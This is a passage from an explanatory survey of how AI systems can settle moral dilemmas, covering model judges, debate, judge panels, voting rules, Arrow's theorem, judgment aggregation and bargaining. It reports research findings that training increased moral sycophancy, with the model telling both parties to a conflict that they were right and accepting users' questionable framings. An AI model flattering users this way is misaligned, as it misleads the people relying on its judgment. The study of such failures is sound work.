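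The smart home also has to do something when its judge abstains. Waiting amounts to doing nothing, which is one of the three options and the one the manufacturer prefers. The designer could have the home ask a person instead, but would then have to choose between a parent and a police officer, which is the choice the agents were arguing about.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the judge because they wanted to use it for training. They hypothesized that a model rewarded for good moral arguments would also make better moral judgments. They had Gemma-4 31B extract conflicts from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and express each as a situation with two duties. A logic solver then checked that a person in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The solver treats every duty as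 absolute, so it doesn't check whether one outweighs the other. Some of the 156 may therefore not be genuine dilemmas by the strict definition in the first section.

The training had four steps:

1. The researchers combined each dilemma with five ethical frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which gave 780 prompts.
2. Gemma-4 4B wrote eight answers to each prompt, arguing from the assigned framework.
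3. The same model compared every answer with every other. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and it judged each pair in both orders, for a total of 56 judgments per prompt. It considered 15 aspects of argument quality, but only its overall preference counted towards the reward. Flips counted as ties.
4. The program turned the wins, losses and ties into a strength for each answer, subtracted the length penalty, and adjusted the model to make answers like the stronger ones more likely.

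The strengths come from a formula in which answer i, with strength sᵢ, beats answer j with probability

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + ν·exp(sⱼ)).

The number ν is greater than 1 and allows ties. If two answers are equally strong and ν is 1.5, each wins with probability 0.4, and they tie with probability 0.2.

The researchers then compared the trained model with the original on tests that were not used in training. The first row below covers dilemmas with no clear answer, and the next three come from requests for advice on everyday conflicts.

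| What the model did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the correct moral of a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training halved the order flips, a large improvement by one common measure of consistency. But the model was almost as likely as before to tell both parties to a conflict that they were right, a tendency known as moral sycophancy. It also accepted questionable framings more often and understood fables slightly less well. If the teenager and then a parent described the smart home case to such a model, it might agree with each of them, and more firmly than it would have before training.

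The model had mostly learned a way of writing. It used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often. Words like "must" were more strongly associated with reward than any other feature analyzed. This happened under all five frameworks, so training did not lead the model to favor a particular moral theory.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the premise in the user's message because it is the easiest one available. They did not test this directly, but another of their results is consistent with it. Without any training, four carefully chosen examples in the prompt reduced the original model's order flips to 2.1% and its moral sycophancy to 26.8%, and the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

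The drop on fables is small, and that test allows only one correct moral per fable. The researchers trained only one size of model, once in each setup. However, the same pattern appeared in two variations, one that used invented dilemmas instead of literary ones and one that also trained the model's private reasoning. The increase in accepting the user's framing also appeared in the larger Gemma model. Because every version judged itself, the study can't show whether a separate judge would have avoided the problem.

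The trained model's steadiness in answering dilemmas didn't carry over to judging arguments. When it judged the human-written pairs, its verdicts flipped on 38.5% of them, up from 29.9% before training. A designer therefore has to test how steadily a model judges arguments before using it as a judge.

### The same dilemma in other words

The wording of the case and the instructions can also sway a verdict, though they are as irrelevant to it as order is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measured how often this happens in four models, using 2,939 Reddit posts and a smaller sample for the changes to the instructions.

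| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as an added irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to sway the judge | 10.8% |
| A different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| The same instructions in the system message instead of the user's message | 22.5% |

The figure for small edits may be mostly noise, since the models changed 4% to 13% of their verdicts when they judged the same text again. The other wording changes had clearer effects, though not always the intended ones. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea when caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him.

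Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable. When the wording changed, 54.0% of them changed, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that blamed only the other party. Wording apparently matters most in evenly balanced conflicts, which most resemble dilemmas. Even models that reason at length changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

These models judged stories rather than debates, but a debate judge also reads a case description and instructions that someone has to write. Asking for the explanation before the verdict led to more verdicts of shared blame or no blame (20.5% compared with 15.2%), so the wording of the judge's prompt is in effect part of the selection rule. Explaining first seems more careful, but there is no independent answer to show that it is more accurate.

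Swapping the order of the arguments does nothing about this. A designer could extend the same idea by describing the smart home case to the judge twice, once from the teenager's point of view and once from the parents', and accepting a verdict only if the judge reaches it both times. The judge would then abstain more often, and the home would again need a default action in the meantime.

### Whether debate helps the judge

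A judge with all these weaknesses may still decide better after hearing both sides than it would alone. Researchers have mostly tested this on factual questions, where they can check the answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts mixed early results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker models judge correctly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that without such hidden information, judges didn't consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly. Debate can evidently give a judge missing facts, such as why the teenager smokes, but it is less clear that it improves the judge's reasoning about facts that everyone already has.

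Later experiments added people with strong prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o. In some sessions, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. In others, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser stayed roughly the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

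Both groups improved by about seven percentage points with debate. Debate helped people with mainstream views mainly by protecting them from bad advice. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser but only 8.6% of debates. Sceptics improved by five points even with the single adviser, and the advantage of debate for them was too small to rule out chance.

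Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three turns each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who saw the debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a single adviser. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be a return towards chance. Answers that people were confident in after the debate were more often correct. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% of all answers were correct, compared with 75.0% of those given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These confident answers made up 27.6% of the total.

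Models benefited less reliably. Without instructions to hold any particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be due to chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues were more positive about model judges. When they gave models personas with demographic details and beliefs like those of the participants, the models reached 78.5% after debates, compared with 69.8% for models without personas and 70.1% for people. The persona and the choice of model both apparently matter, but these experiments don't let a designer predict which models a debate will mislead.

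The results for human judges are fairly encouraging, but it is unclear whether they apply to moral dilemmas. A debater who defends a false claim about COVID-19 has to contradict evidence that the opponent can cite, while neither side in the smart home dilemma has to say anything false. A model judge may also benefit much less from debate on ethical questions, because models were poor at telling good moral objections from bad ones.

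### Panels of judges

A designer can replace the single judge with several. In D3, a judge scores the advocates' arguments as the debate proceeds, but a jury makes the final decision. Each juror reads the whole transcript and scores both sides independently, and the majority wins. The judge's scores only break ties. The jurors are copies of one model with personas such as a retired ethics professor or a social worker.

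Harrasse and colleagues tested D3 on comparisons between two chatbot answers, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role, and checked the verdicts against human preferences.

| Jury | Agreement with people | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

Adding jurors made the verdicts more accurate and more consistent, because a majority vote cancels out some individual errors. If the jurors erred independently and every comparison were equally hard, a majority of five would agree with people about 87% of the time, so the observed 81.3% suggests that the copies often made the same mistake. Personas helped on subjective tasks, such as writing and ethics, but made almost no difference on coding and mathematics. However, deciding which answer a user would prefer is a different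 task from deciding a moral dilemma.

The judges can also talk to one another before they decide. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes ChatEval, where judges with different personas discuss an answer before rating it. Their ratings correlated with human ratings roughly 10% to 16% better than a single model's did. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) uses a simpler arrangement from ChatEval, in which one model gives a verdict, a critic is encouraged to disagree, and the first model makes the final decision.

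Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that judges who debated among themselves were more accurate than a majority vote without debate. The paper also offers a proof that debate makes correct verdicts more likely. This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues' proof that debate leaves average accuracy unchanged, so the two proofs must rest on different assumptions about how models respond to arguments. After each round, Hu and colleagues' system estimates how the number of correct judges is distributed, and it ends the debate once that distribution hardly changes. This saves computation, but the distribution can also stabilize when the panel has settled on a wrong answer or remains split over a dilemma.

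Carro and colleagues got less favourable results from discussion. For human judges, the most accurate method was a confidence-weighted majority vote after the debate, which was right 65.3% of the time. Letting the judges discuss the debate before voting did not improve accuracy. The researchers also tested panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing some copies to hold a true general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. Requiring these panels to reach consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. For panels in which most judges had started with the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

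Conformity explains much of this. When panels were not required to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, and those in the majority 8.2% of the time. In these panels, minority judges with the true belief gave up the correct answer more often (25.8%) than those with the false belief adopted it (17.7%).

Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven judges, which combined several models and different personas. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though the drop may be due to chance. Judges in the minority on mixed panels were also more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Carro and colleagues changed the models and added the personas at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly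 improve any of the panels.

A mixed panel can correct mistakes that only some of its members make, but not a leaning they all share. If one model favours the first argument and another favours the last, their errors tend to cancel out. But suppose five different models judge the smart home debate and all care more about privacy than about minor drug offences. They would agree to tell only the parents, whichever side argued first and perhaps whatever the wording, and the law's agent would lose every time, however well it argued. The debate was about whether that leaning is a bias or the right moral view, and the panel's agreement is no evidence either way.

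## Deciding by vote

D3's jurors vote on a debate they took no part in. The agents that argued can also vote themselves after the debate, either on the options or on the reasons behind them. The result then no longer depends on a judge's habits, but somebody has to choose a rule for counting the votes, and different rules can produce different verdicts from the same ballots.

### Counting the same ballots in different ways

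The scores invented for the smart home imply these rankings, where "police" is short for telling both the parents and the police:

| Stakeholder | Weight | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.35 | Parents | Nothing | Police |
| Manufacturer | 0.20 | Nothing | Parents | Police |
| Law | 0.45 | Police | Parents | Nothing |

If only first choices count, telling the police wins with 0.45, ahead of telling the parents (0.35) and doing nothing (0.20).

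Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time. Telling the parents beats telling the police by 0.55 to 0.45, because the manufacturer sides with the family, and beats doing nothing by 0.80 to 0.20. Doing nothing also beats telling the police by 0.55 to 0.45, so the option that wins the first-choice count loses to both of the others.

The Borda count gives an option two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Here, the points are multiplied by the weights. Telling the parents gets 0.35 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.35, telling the police gets 0.90 and doing nothing gets 0.75. Adding up the weighted scores instead of using the rankings also favours telling the parents, which gets 7.15, against 4.50 and 3.40 for the other two options.

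In pairwise comparisons, telling the parents beats both alternatives unless the law or the manufacturer holds at least half of the total weight. This compromise is therefore robust to most changes in the weights, but an option that everyone can tolerate may still be wrong. If the home has a duty to report the crime, telling the parents does not fulfill it.

### When majorities form a cycle

Suppose the manufacturer's lawyers decide that silence is safest, but that if the company passes on evidence of a crime to anyone, the authorities should get it too. The manufacturer now ranks doing nothing first, telling the police second and telling the parents last. Telling the parents still beats doing nothing, by 0.80 to 0.20, and doing nothing beats telling the police, by 0.55 to 0.45. But telling the police now beats telling the parents, by 0.65 to 0.35, so whichever option the home chooses, a majority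 prefers another.

A designer could hold two votes in a row, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If the first vote is between parents and nothing, the police option wins. If it is between nothing and police, the parents option wins, and if it is between police and parents, doing nothing wins. The outcome changes with the order of the votes, and no agent's bias causes this.

Other rules always produce a winner, barring ties. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to the next choice on each ballot. Ranked pairs resolves a three-way cycle by ignoring the majority with the smallest margin.

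| Rule | Original rankings | With the manufacturer's new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First choices | Police | Police |
| Pairwise majority | Parents | No winner |
| Borda count | Parents | Parents (1.15 to 1.10) |
| Instant runoff | Parents | Police |
| Ranked pairs | Parents | Police |

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each choose a different winner. All three rules are well established, so a designer can't choose among them by reputation.

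### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 explains why no rule for combining rankings avoids every such problem. Arrow asked for a rule with these properties:

- **Any rankings:** it works whatever rankings the voters submit.
- **A full group ranking:** it ranks all the options without cycles.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
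- **Unanimity:** if every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship has all four properties. A dictatorship here means that one voter's preferences always become the group's. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem covers rules that only pick a winner.

A designer could give up the first property if the voters' rankings were predictable. In the original smart home rankings, no voter ranks telling the parents last, so any voter who prefers another option to it ranks that option first. If a majority prefers a particular option to telling the parents, that option therefore beats every other, and there can be no cycle. But the designer can't guarantee such rankings, as the manufacturer's change of mind shows.

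Allowing an incomplete ranking is more honest in a real dilemma, since the group may have no view about which of two options is better. But the home would then sometimes get no instruction, as happened with the grounded extension. A dictatorship is perfectly consistent and always gives an instruction. Putting the law first in every case would be a dictatorship, and the family would have good reason to object.

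Conitzer and colleagues conclude that independence is the property to weaken. The Borda count violates it. With the manufacturer's new ranking, telling the parents narrowly beats telling the police. If the designer removes the option of doing nothing, telling the police wins by 0.65 to 0.35, although no one has changed their mind about the other two.

This apparent defect has some merit, because the number of options a voter places between two others is a rough sign of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other, and a rule that satisfies independence cannot use that information. A weaker defence is that new options change what people think of the old ones. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) adds a fourth option, telling the smoker, to the smart home case. A stakeholder who had regarded telling the parents as the gentlest response might now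 find it heavy-handed. But then the stakeholder's own ranking would have changed, and independence allows the group's ranking to change in response.

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so a designer can also avoid it by using scores, provided that a point means the same thing whichever stakeholder gives it. In the smart home, telling the police wins if the law's points should count more than about 2.2 times as much as everyone else's, but the ballots don't show whether they should.

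### Near-copies and the vote inside a model

Some voting rules that violate independence can pick a different winner when someone splits one option into several. Suppose the home can contact the police by phone, email or online form, and everyone prefers these methods in that order but otherwise keeps the original rankings. With five options, a first place is worth four points. Telling only the parents now gets 2.45 and phoning the police gets 2.90, so the designer has changed the Borda winner by listing the same act three times. In pairwise votes, telling only the parents still beats every version of telling the police by 0.55 to 0.45.

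The same weakness may affect the agents themselves. Developers commonly train language models on human preferences by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better. A program then fits a score to each answer so that the scores predict these choices, using the same formula as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues but without ties. Further training makes the model more likely to give answers with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the scores rank answers as a Borda count would under ideal conditions, where the program has data on how many people prefer each answer to each other one and can assign any scores. This is because the best-fitting scores make each answer's average predicted win rate equal its actual average win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers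 by their actual average win rates, which is the Borda order. If the smart home's options were answers, their average win rates would be 0.675 for telling the parents, 0.45 for telling the police and 0.375 for doing nothing, which are half their Borda points.

Real training uses sparse data and a less flexible scoring function, so the match is only approximate. Still, an agent's training may already have combined people's preferences much as a vote would, in a way that favours answers few people strongly dislike, before the agent enters a moral debate. Critics of the Borda count object that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. This effect may be one reason for the leaning towards uncontroversial options that Zohny suspected in o3, though nobody has shown that it is.

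Near-copies are a risk here because a language model can phrase one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues point out that the scores may then reflect how often an answer appeared in the sample as well as how much people liked it. Some developers first reduce each comparison to its majority verdict, so the rule counts pairwise wins instead. In the smart home case, that would move "do nothing" from last place to second, ahead of "tell the police".

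### Voting on reasons instead of conclusions

Liao and colleagues objected to a majority poll because it leaves out the stakeholders' reasons. Stakeholders could vote on the reasons too, but the resulting majority decisions can contradict each other. Suppose the home must report the smoking only if both the smoking is illegal and illegal acts must be reported. The family accepts the duty to report illegal acts but doubts that the smoking is illegal, while the manufacturer accepts that it is illegal but denies the duty.

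| Stakeholder | The act is illegal | Illegal acts must be reported | The home must report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturer | Yes | No | No |
| Family | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each stakeholder is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Using the weights from the earlier example doesn't help, because the premises have support of 0.65 and 0.80 while the conclusion has 0.45.

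Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting rules share this problem with majority voting. They considered rules that accept any consistent set of individual judgments, give every voter the same influence and treat every proposition alike. No such rule always yields a complete and consistent set of group judgments when the propositions include two premises and their conjunction.

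The table is enough to prove this for three voters. If all voters and propositions count equally, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many voters accept it. Two voters accept each premise, and two accept that the home need not report. If two votes are enough, the group accepts three statements that cannot all be true. If two are not enough, the group must accept the opposite of each, since it has to take a side. It then accepts that the act is not illegal, that illegal acts need not be reported and that the home must report the act, which is also inconsistent.

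One way out is to vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion. The home then reports the smoking and can explain why, although two of the three stakeholders think it shouldn't. If the vote is only on the conclusion, the home stays silent, but the group has no shared reason to give the law's agent, which lost. Liao and colleagues want the home to explain its decision, which favours voting on premises.

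Voting on the premises may also be more accurate, if the agents judge each one independently and are right more often than not. A later section examines these conditions with the jury theorem. They could hold for a question such as whether an act is illegal. But someone has to decide what counts as a premise, and that choice can determine the verdict. Voting on premises also tempts the family to deny a duty it believes in to block the conclusion.

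Requiring more than two thirds support for acceptance also avoids the contradiction. If three statements can't all be true, every consistent voter rejects at least one of them, so the statements' shares of support add up to at most 2 and can't all exceed two thirds. With the smart home's weights, only the duty to report passes this threshold. The group would agree that illegal acts must be reported but leave open whether this act is illegal, so the home would again have no instruction.

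### Voting on an argument graph

Arguments in a graph depend on one another much as premises and conclusions do. In *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014) studied agents that share a graph but disagree about which of its arguments to accept. Each agent labels every argument accepted, rejected or undecided under the conditions given earlier, so an agent can reject an argument only if it accepts one of that argument's attackers. The simplest way to combine the labels is to give each argument the label that most agents chose for it.

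The result of a vote can break the rules that every agent followed. Suppose the argument for calling the police faces two objections: that the smoking is medical, and that the parents are already dealing with it. Each objection and its counterargument attack each other, so an agent can reasonably accept either one.

| Argument | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smoking is medical | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
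| The parents are dealing with it | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| The home should call the police | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |

The group rejects the argument for calling the police and both objections to it. An engineer who asked why the home didn't call the police would find no accepted reason in the record.

Awad and colleagues prove four impossibility theorems about rules for combining such labels. One proof is especially short. Suppose X and Y attack each other and both attack Z. Half the agents accept X, the other half accept Y, and all reject Z. A rule that treats all agents equally and all arguments equally must give X and Y the same label. It can't accept both, because they attack each other. If it accepts neither, Z has no accepted attacker, so the group can't legitimately reject Z, even though every agent does.

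That proof relies on a tie, but another theorem shows that removing ties isn't enough. For some graphs, when the number of agents is divisible by three, a rule that treats agents and arguments equally and never picks a label nobody chose will sometimes produce an illegitimate result.

Majority labelling never accepts two arguments when one attacks the other. It also always gives a legitimate result on certain graphs, such as those where each argument has at most one attacker that could be undecided. These conditions are restrictive, but other graphs can be safe too. In the smart home's five-argument graph, any agent that accepts the parents' argument A must also accept the manufacturer's argument C and reject the law's argument B. Because each agent's votes on the three arguments are linked in this way, the group can't contradict itself.

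A vote could therefore settle the tie between the two preferred extensions in that graph. Liao and colleagues mention the number and importance of stakeholders as a possible basis for choosing, but leave this to future work. With the invented weights, the family and the manufacturer would back {A, C, E} with a combined weight of 0.55, and the home would not call the police. In graphs where voting argument by argument fails, agents could vote on whole extensions, which are legitimate by construction. This gives up the principle that an argument's label should depend only on the votes about it. Awad and colleagues call that principle questionable here, because the attacks already make the arguments depend on each other.

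### Votes that a program predicts

A machine that meets a new dilemma can't wait for people to vote, so *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Noothigattu and colleagues, proposed predicting the result. The system used data from 1.3 million participants in the Moral Machine, the website on self-driving cars described earlier. It learned a model of each participant's preferences, averaged these into one model of the population, and used that model to predict which option voters would choose in a new case. The averaged model assumes that all the options can be placed on one scale of appeal. Under that assumption, the predicted majority preferences never form a cycle and the usual voting rules agree on the winner, so the system avoids Arrow's problem.

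Averaging also lets minorities win less than their proportional share of disputed cases. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analysed a population of two groups and found this shortfall, which grows the more the groups disagree. As a simple example, each group's priorities can be drawn as an arrow on a plane whose two axes are features of a case, with cases spread evenly in all directions. If 30% of people have priorities at right angles to everyone else's, the average arrow gives their preferred outcome in about 26% of disputes. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, that falls to about one in eight. A lottery that picked one person's preferences for each case would give the minority 30%, and the next section discusses lotteries further.

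Even a perfect prediction of the popular choice would not show that the choice is right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) asks how anyone could tell that such a system's decision is "in fact" moral. According to *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), the system's developers claimed only that it makes "credible" decisions, and people may base their preferences on things other than ethics. The paper also points out that leaving race and ethnicity out of the scenarios is already an ethical choice. A defender could reply that the method was meant for cases where no one can agree on a standard of correctness. That is a fair reason to accept the method, but then the developers should not present its output as the moral answer.

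The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, used predicted votes to choose a statement that a small group of people might endorse. The members wrote down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted several statements. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule based on pairwise comparisons picked one. The members then criticised it, and the system produced a revised version in the same way. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

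Here people could read the winning draft and object to it, which the passengers of a self-driving car could not do. The method is also better suited to finding common ground than to making a decision. For example, the smart home's stakeholders might all endorse a statement that the teenager's welfare comes first and the law deserves respect, but still disagree about whether to call the police.

### Pooling the models' own moral scores

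Yuan, Zhang and colleagues pooled the judgments of language models instead of people. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025), they had models rate how morally acceptable the conduct in 42,501 Reddit dilemmas was, on a scale from 0 to 1, under each of five moral theories. The pooled verdict is a probability that the conduct is acceptable, and more reliable models have more influence on it.

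The program isn't given the correct verdicts, so it estimates them and the models' reliability together. It starts with a guess about each model's typical scores for acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and uses these guesses to calculate the probability that the conduct in each case is acceptable. It then uses those probabilities to improve its estimates of the typical scores, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

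In a pool of four models, GPT-4o mini gave an average score of 0.66 to conduct that the pool found acceptable and 0.42 to the rest. Llama 2 13B averaged 0.53 and 0.40, so its scores were less useful for telling the two groups apart. The published averages and spreads imply that a score of 0.4 from GPT-4o mini multiplies the odds against acceptability by about 6.7, compared with about 1.6 for the same score from Llama 2.

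This weighting protects the pool from noise. When the researchers added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, a plain average ended up closer to the fake model's answers than to those of any real model, while the reliability method was largely unaffected. The researchers also retrained Llama 2 13B's internal representation of the words for two theories to bring it closer to the consensus. On deontology, its agreement with the pool rose from 37.7 to 59.0 out of 100. In a pool of four models, all of them Llama, retraining the weakest in the same way reduced its agreement. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a clear consensus among the four.

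"Reliable" here means in agreement with the other models. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence rather than correctness. But a model that was right about a moral question when the others were wrong would lose influence, and retraining could then teach it their mistake.

### When every theory prefers the option that loses

Pooling can also weight moral theories by credence, the probability a decision-maker assigns to each being correct. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that these weights should change with circumstances. For example, a theory that requires complicated predictions deserves less weight when a robot has little time to compute them. Their main result is that a broad class of methods that adjust weights this way can reject an option that every theory prefers.

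In one example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save only one of two hospital rooms. The left room holds scarce insulin and the right room holds an unconscious patient. One moral theory evaluates each act by its consequences. The other applies rules where it has them and evaluates consequences otherwise. Its rule about saving lives covers the patient but not the insulin.

| | Starting weight | Score for left room | Score for right room | Adjusted weight, left | Adjusted weight, right |
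|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating theory | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Rule-following theory | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

The left room scores higher under both theories, and with the starting weights it wins by 2.2 to 1.2. The adjustment multiplies each theory's weight by the reliability of its evaluation of that room, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The robot's calculations have a reliability of only 0.1, but the rule about saving lives needs no calculation and gets a value of 1. For the left room, both theories require calculations, so their relative weights don't change. For the right room, nearly all the weight moves to the rule-following theory. The totals become 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot saves the patient.

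This can't happen with fixed weights. If every theory gives one option a higher score than another, any average that uses the same weights for both options will too. Szabo and Modgil still think the result is acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, although its departments admitted women at higher rates than men. This happened because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into.

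One weakness of the comparison is that an admission rate of zero has a definite meaning, while the zero on a moral theory's scale is usually arbitrary. Subtracting 3 from both of the rule-following theory's scores makes them 1 and 0. The theory still prefers the left room by as much as before, but the left room now wins by 1 to 0. A verdict that depends on where a theory's scale starts needs a reason for starting it there, and the example gives none. The rescaling also hides that both evaluations of the left room are unreliable. It may well be right to distrust rushed calculations, but a designer could act on that distrust by improving the scores or asking a person, without giving each option its own weights.

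### The case for social choice

Conitzer and colleagues argue for using social choice, the study of collective decisions, despite the many ways voting can go wrong. Developers who train AI systems on the judgments of many people already combine those judgments, they argue, often by a method that nobody has examined. With social choice, developers could at least learn what each method does. The researchers expect a principled approach to be fairer, to catch facts that a narrower group would miss, and to win wider support for the resulting system. It could also allow answers that represent several views when a single answer would leave out something important.

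The Borda result supports their point about hidden methods, since developers can adopt a voting rule without realizing it. The expected gains are less certain. Wider input improves accuracy only if it adds knowledge, and people who lose a vote may not support the system even if its designers chose the rule carefully. Designers also can't use social choice theory to decide which of Arrow's conditions matters least in a moral question, because that is itself a moral judgment.

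Objectors can add that stating a rule openly doesn't make its electorate fair. Conitzer and colleagues consider the ideal electorate to be everyone the system affects, but acknowledge that some, such as small children and animals, may need others to represent them.

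## Deciding by bargaining and in a moral parliament

A vote counts support for a fixed set of options, but parties to a bargain can also change the options. They can settle on one that is nobody's favourite, concede one decision to win another, or agree to a lottery that gives each side a chance. Every party has to consent, so none should end up worse off than if the talks had failed.

Much of the theory comes from philosophers who study moral uncertainty, which means having to act without knowing which moral theory is correct. In their models, the parties are moral theories, and each is weighted by how likely the person thinks it is to be correct. The same mathematics works when the parties are stakeholders, such as the family and the law.

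### Acting without knowing which theory is right

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates the problem using the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner and divides her credence among four views.

| View | Credence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts, including pigs | 30% | Linguine with clams |
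| The welfare of all animals counts, including clams | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always forbidden | 20% | Linguine or curry |

Kira could follow her most credible theory and order the pie, but she would be 60% sure that she was doing wrong. The result also depends on whether she counts variants of a theory separately. Someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split evenly over ten variants, would have to act as an egoist, because each variant gets only 9%.

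She could instead order the dish most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine at 50%. This rule ignores how much is at stake. If she wrongly skips the pie, she loses a little pleasure, but if she wrongly orders it, she has helped pay for the slaughter of a creature that matters morally.

The method with the most support among philosophers is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory. Kira would average each dish's choiceworthiness over the four views, weighted by her credence in each, and pick the dish with the highest average. Newberry and Ord think this would probably be the curry. The weighted sum of scores for the smart home in the previous section is the same calculation if the weights are credences, and it favours telling the parents.

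Averaging requires a common scale, but there is no agreed way to compare an absolute ban on pork with a utilitarian's gains and losses in welfare. The same problem arises in the smart home example, where telling the police wins if the law's points are given enough weight.

An extreme theory can also dominate the average. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time, so even with her tiny credence that they can suffer, helping them has a higher expected value than anything else she could do, and she devotes nearly all her time and money to them. Philosophers call this fanaticism, though some accept the conclusion. One remedy is to rescale the theories so that their scores have the same range or variance, which stops a theory from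 dominating just by using large numbers.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore a different remedy, a formula that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. A party's gain from an option is its score for that option minus its score at the disagreement point. With weights, the formula multiplies the gains like this:

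N(a) = (u₁(a) − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^w₂ × …

Here u₁(a) is the first party's score for option a, d₁ is its score at the disagreement point and w₁ is its weight. The solution is the option or lottery with the highest N among those that leave no party below its disagreement point.

Multiplying the gains favours an even division. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, compare a deal in which two equally weighted parties gain 4 each with one in which they gain 2 and 6. The gains add up to 8 in both deals, but their product is 16 in the first and 12 in the second.

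Nash proved that the unweighted formula is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Rescaling one party's scores changes nothing.
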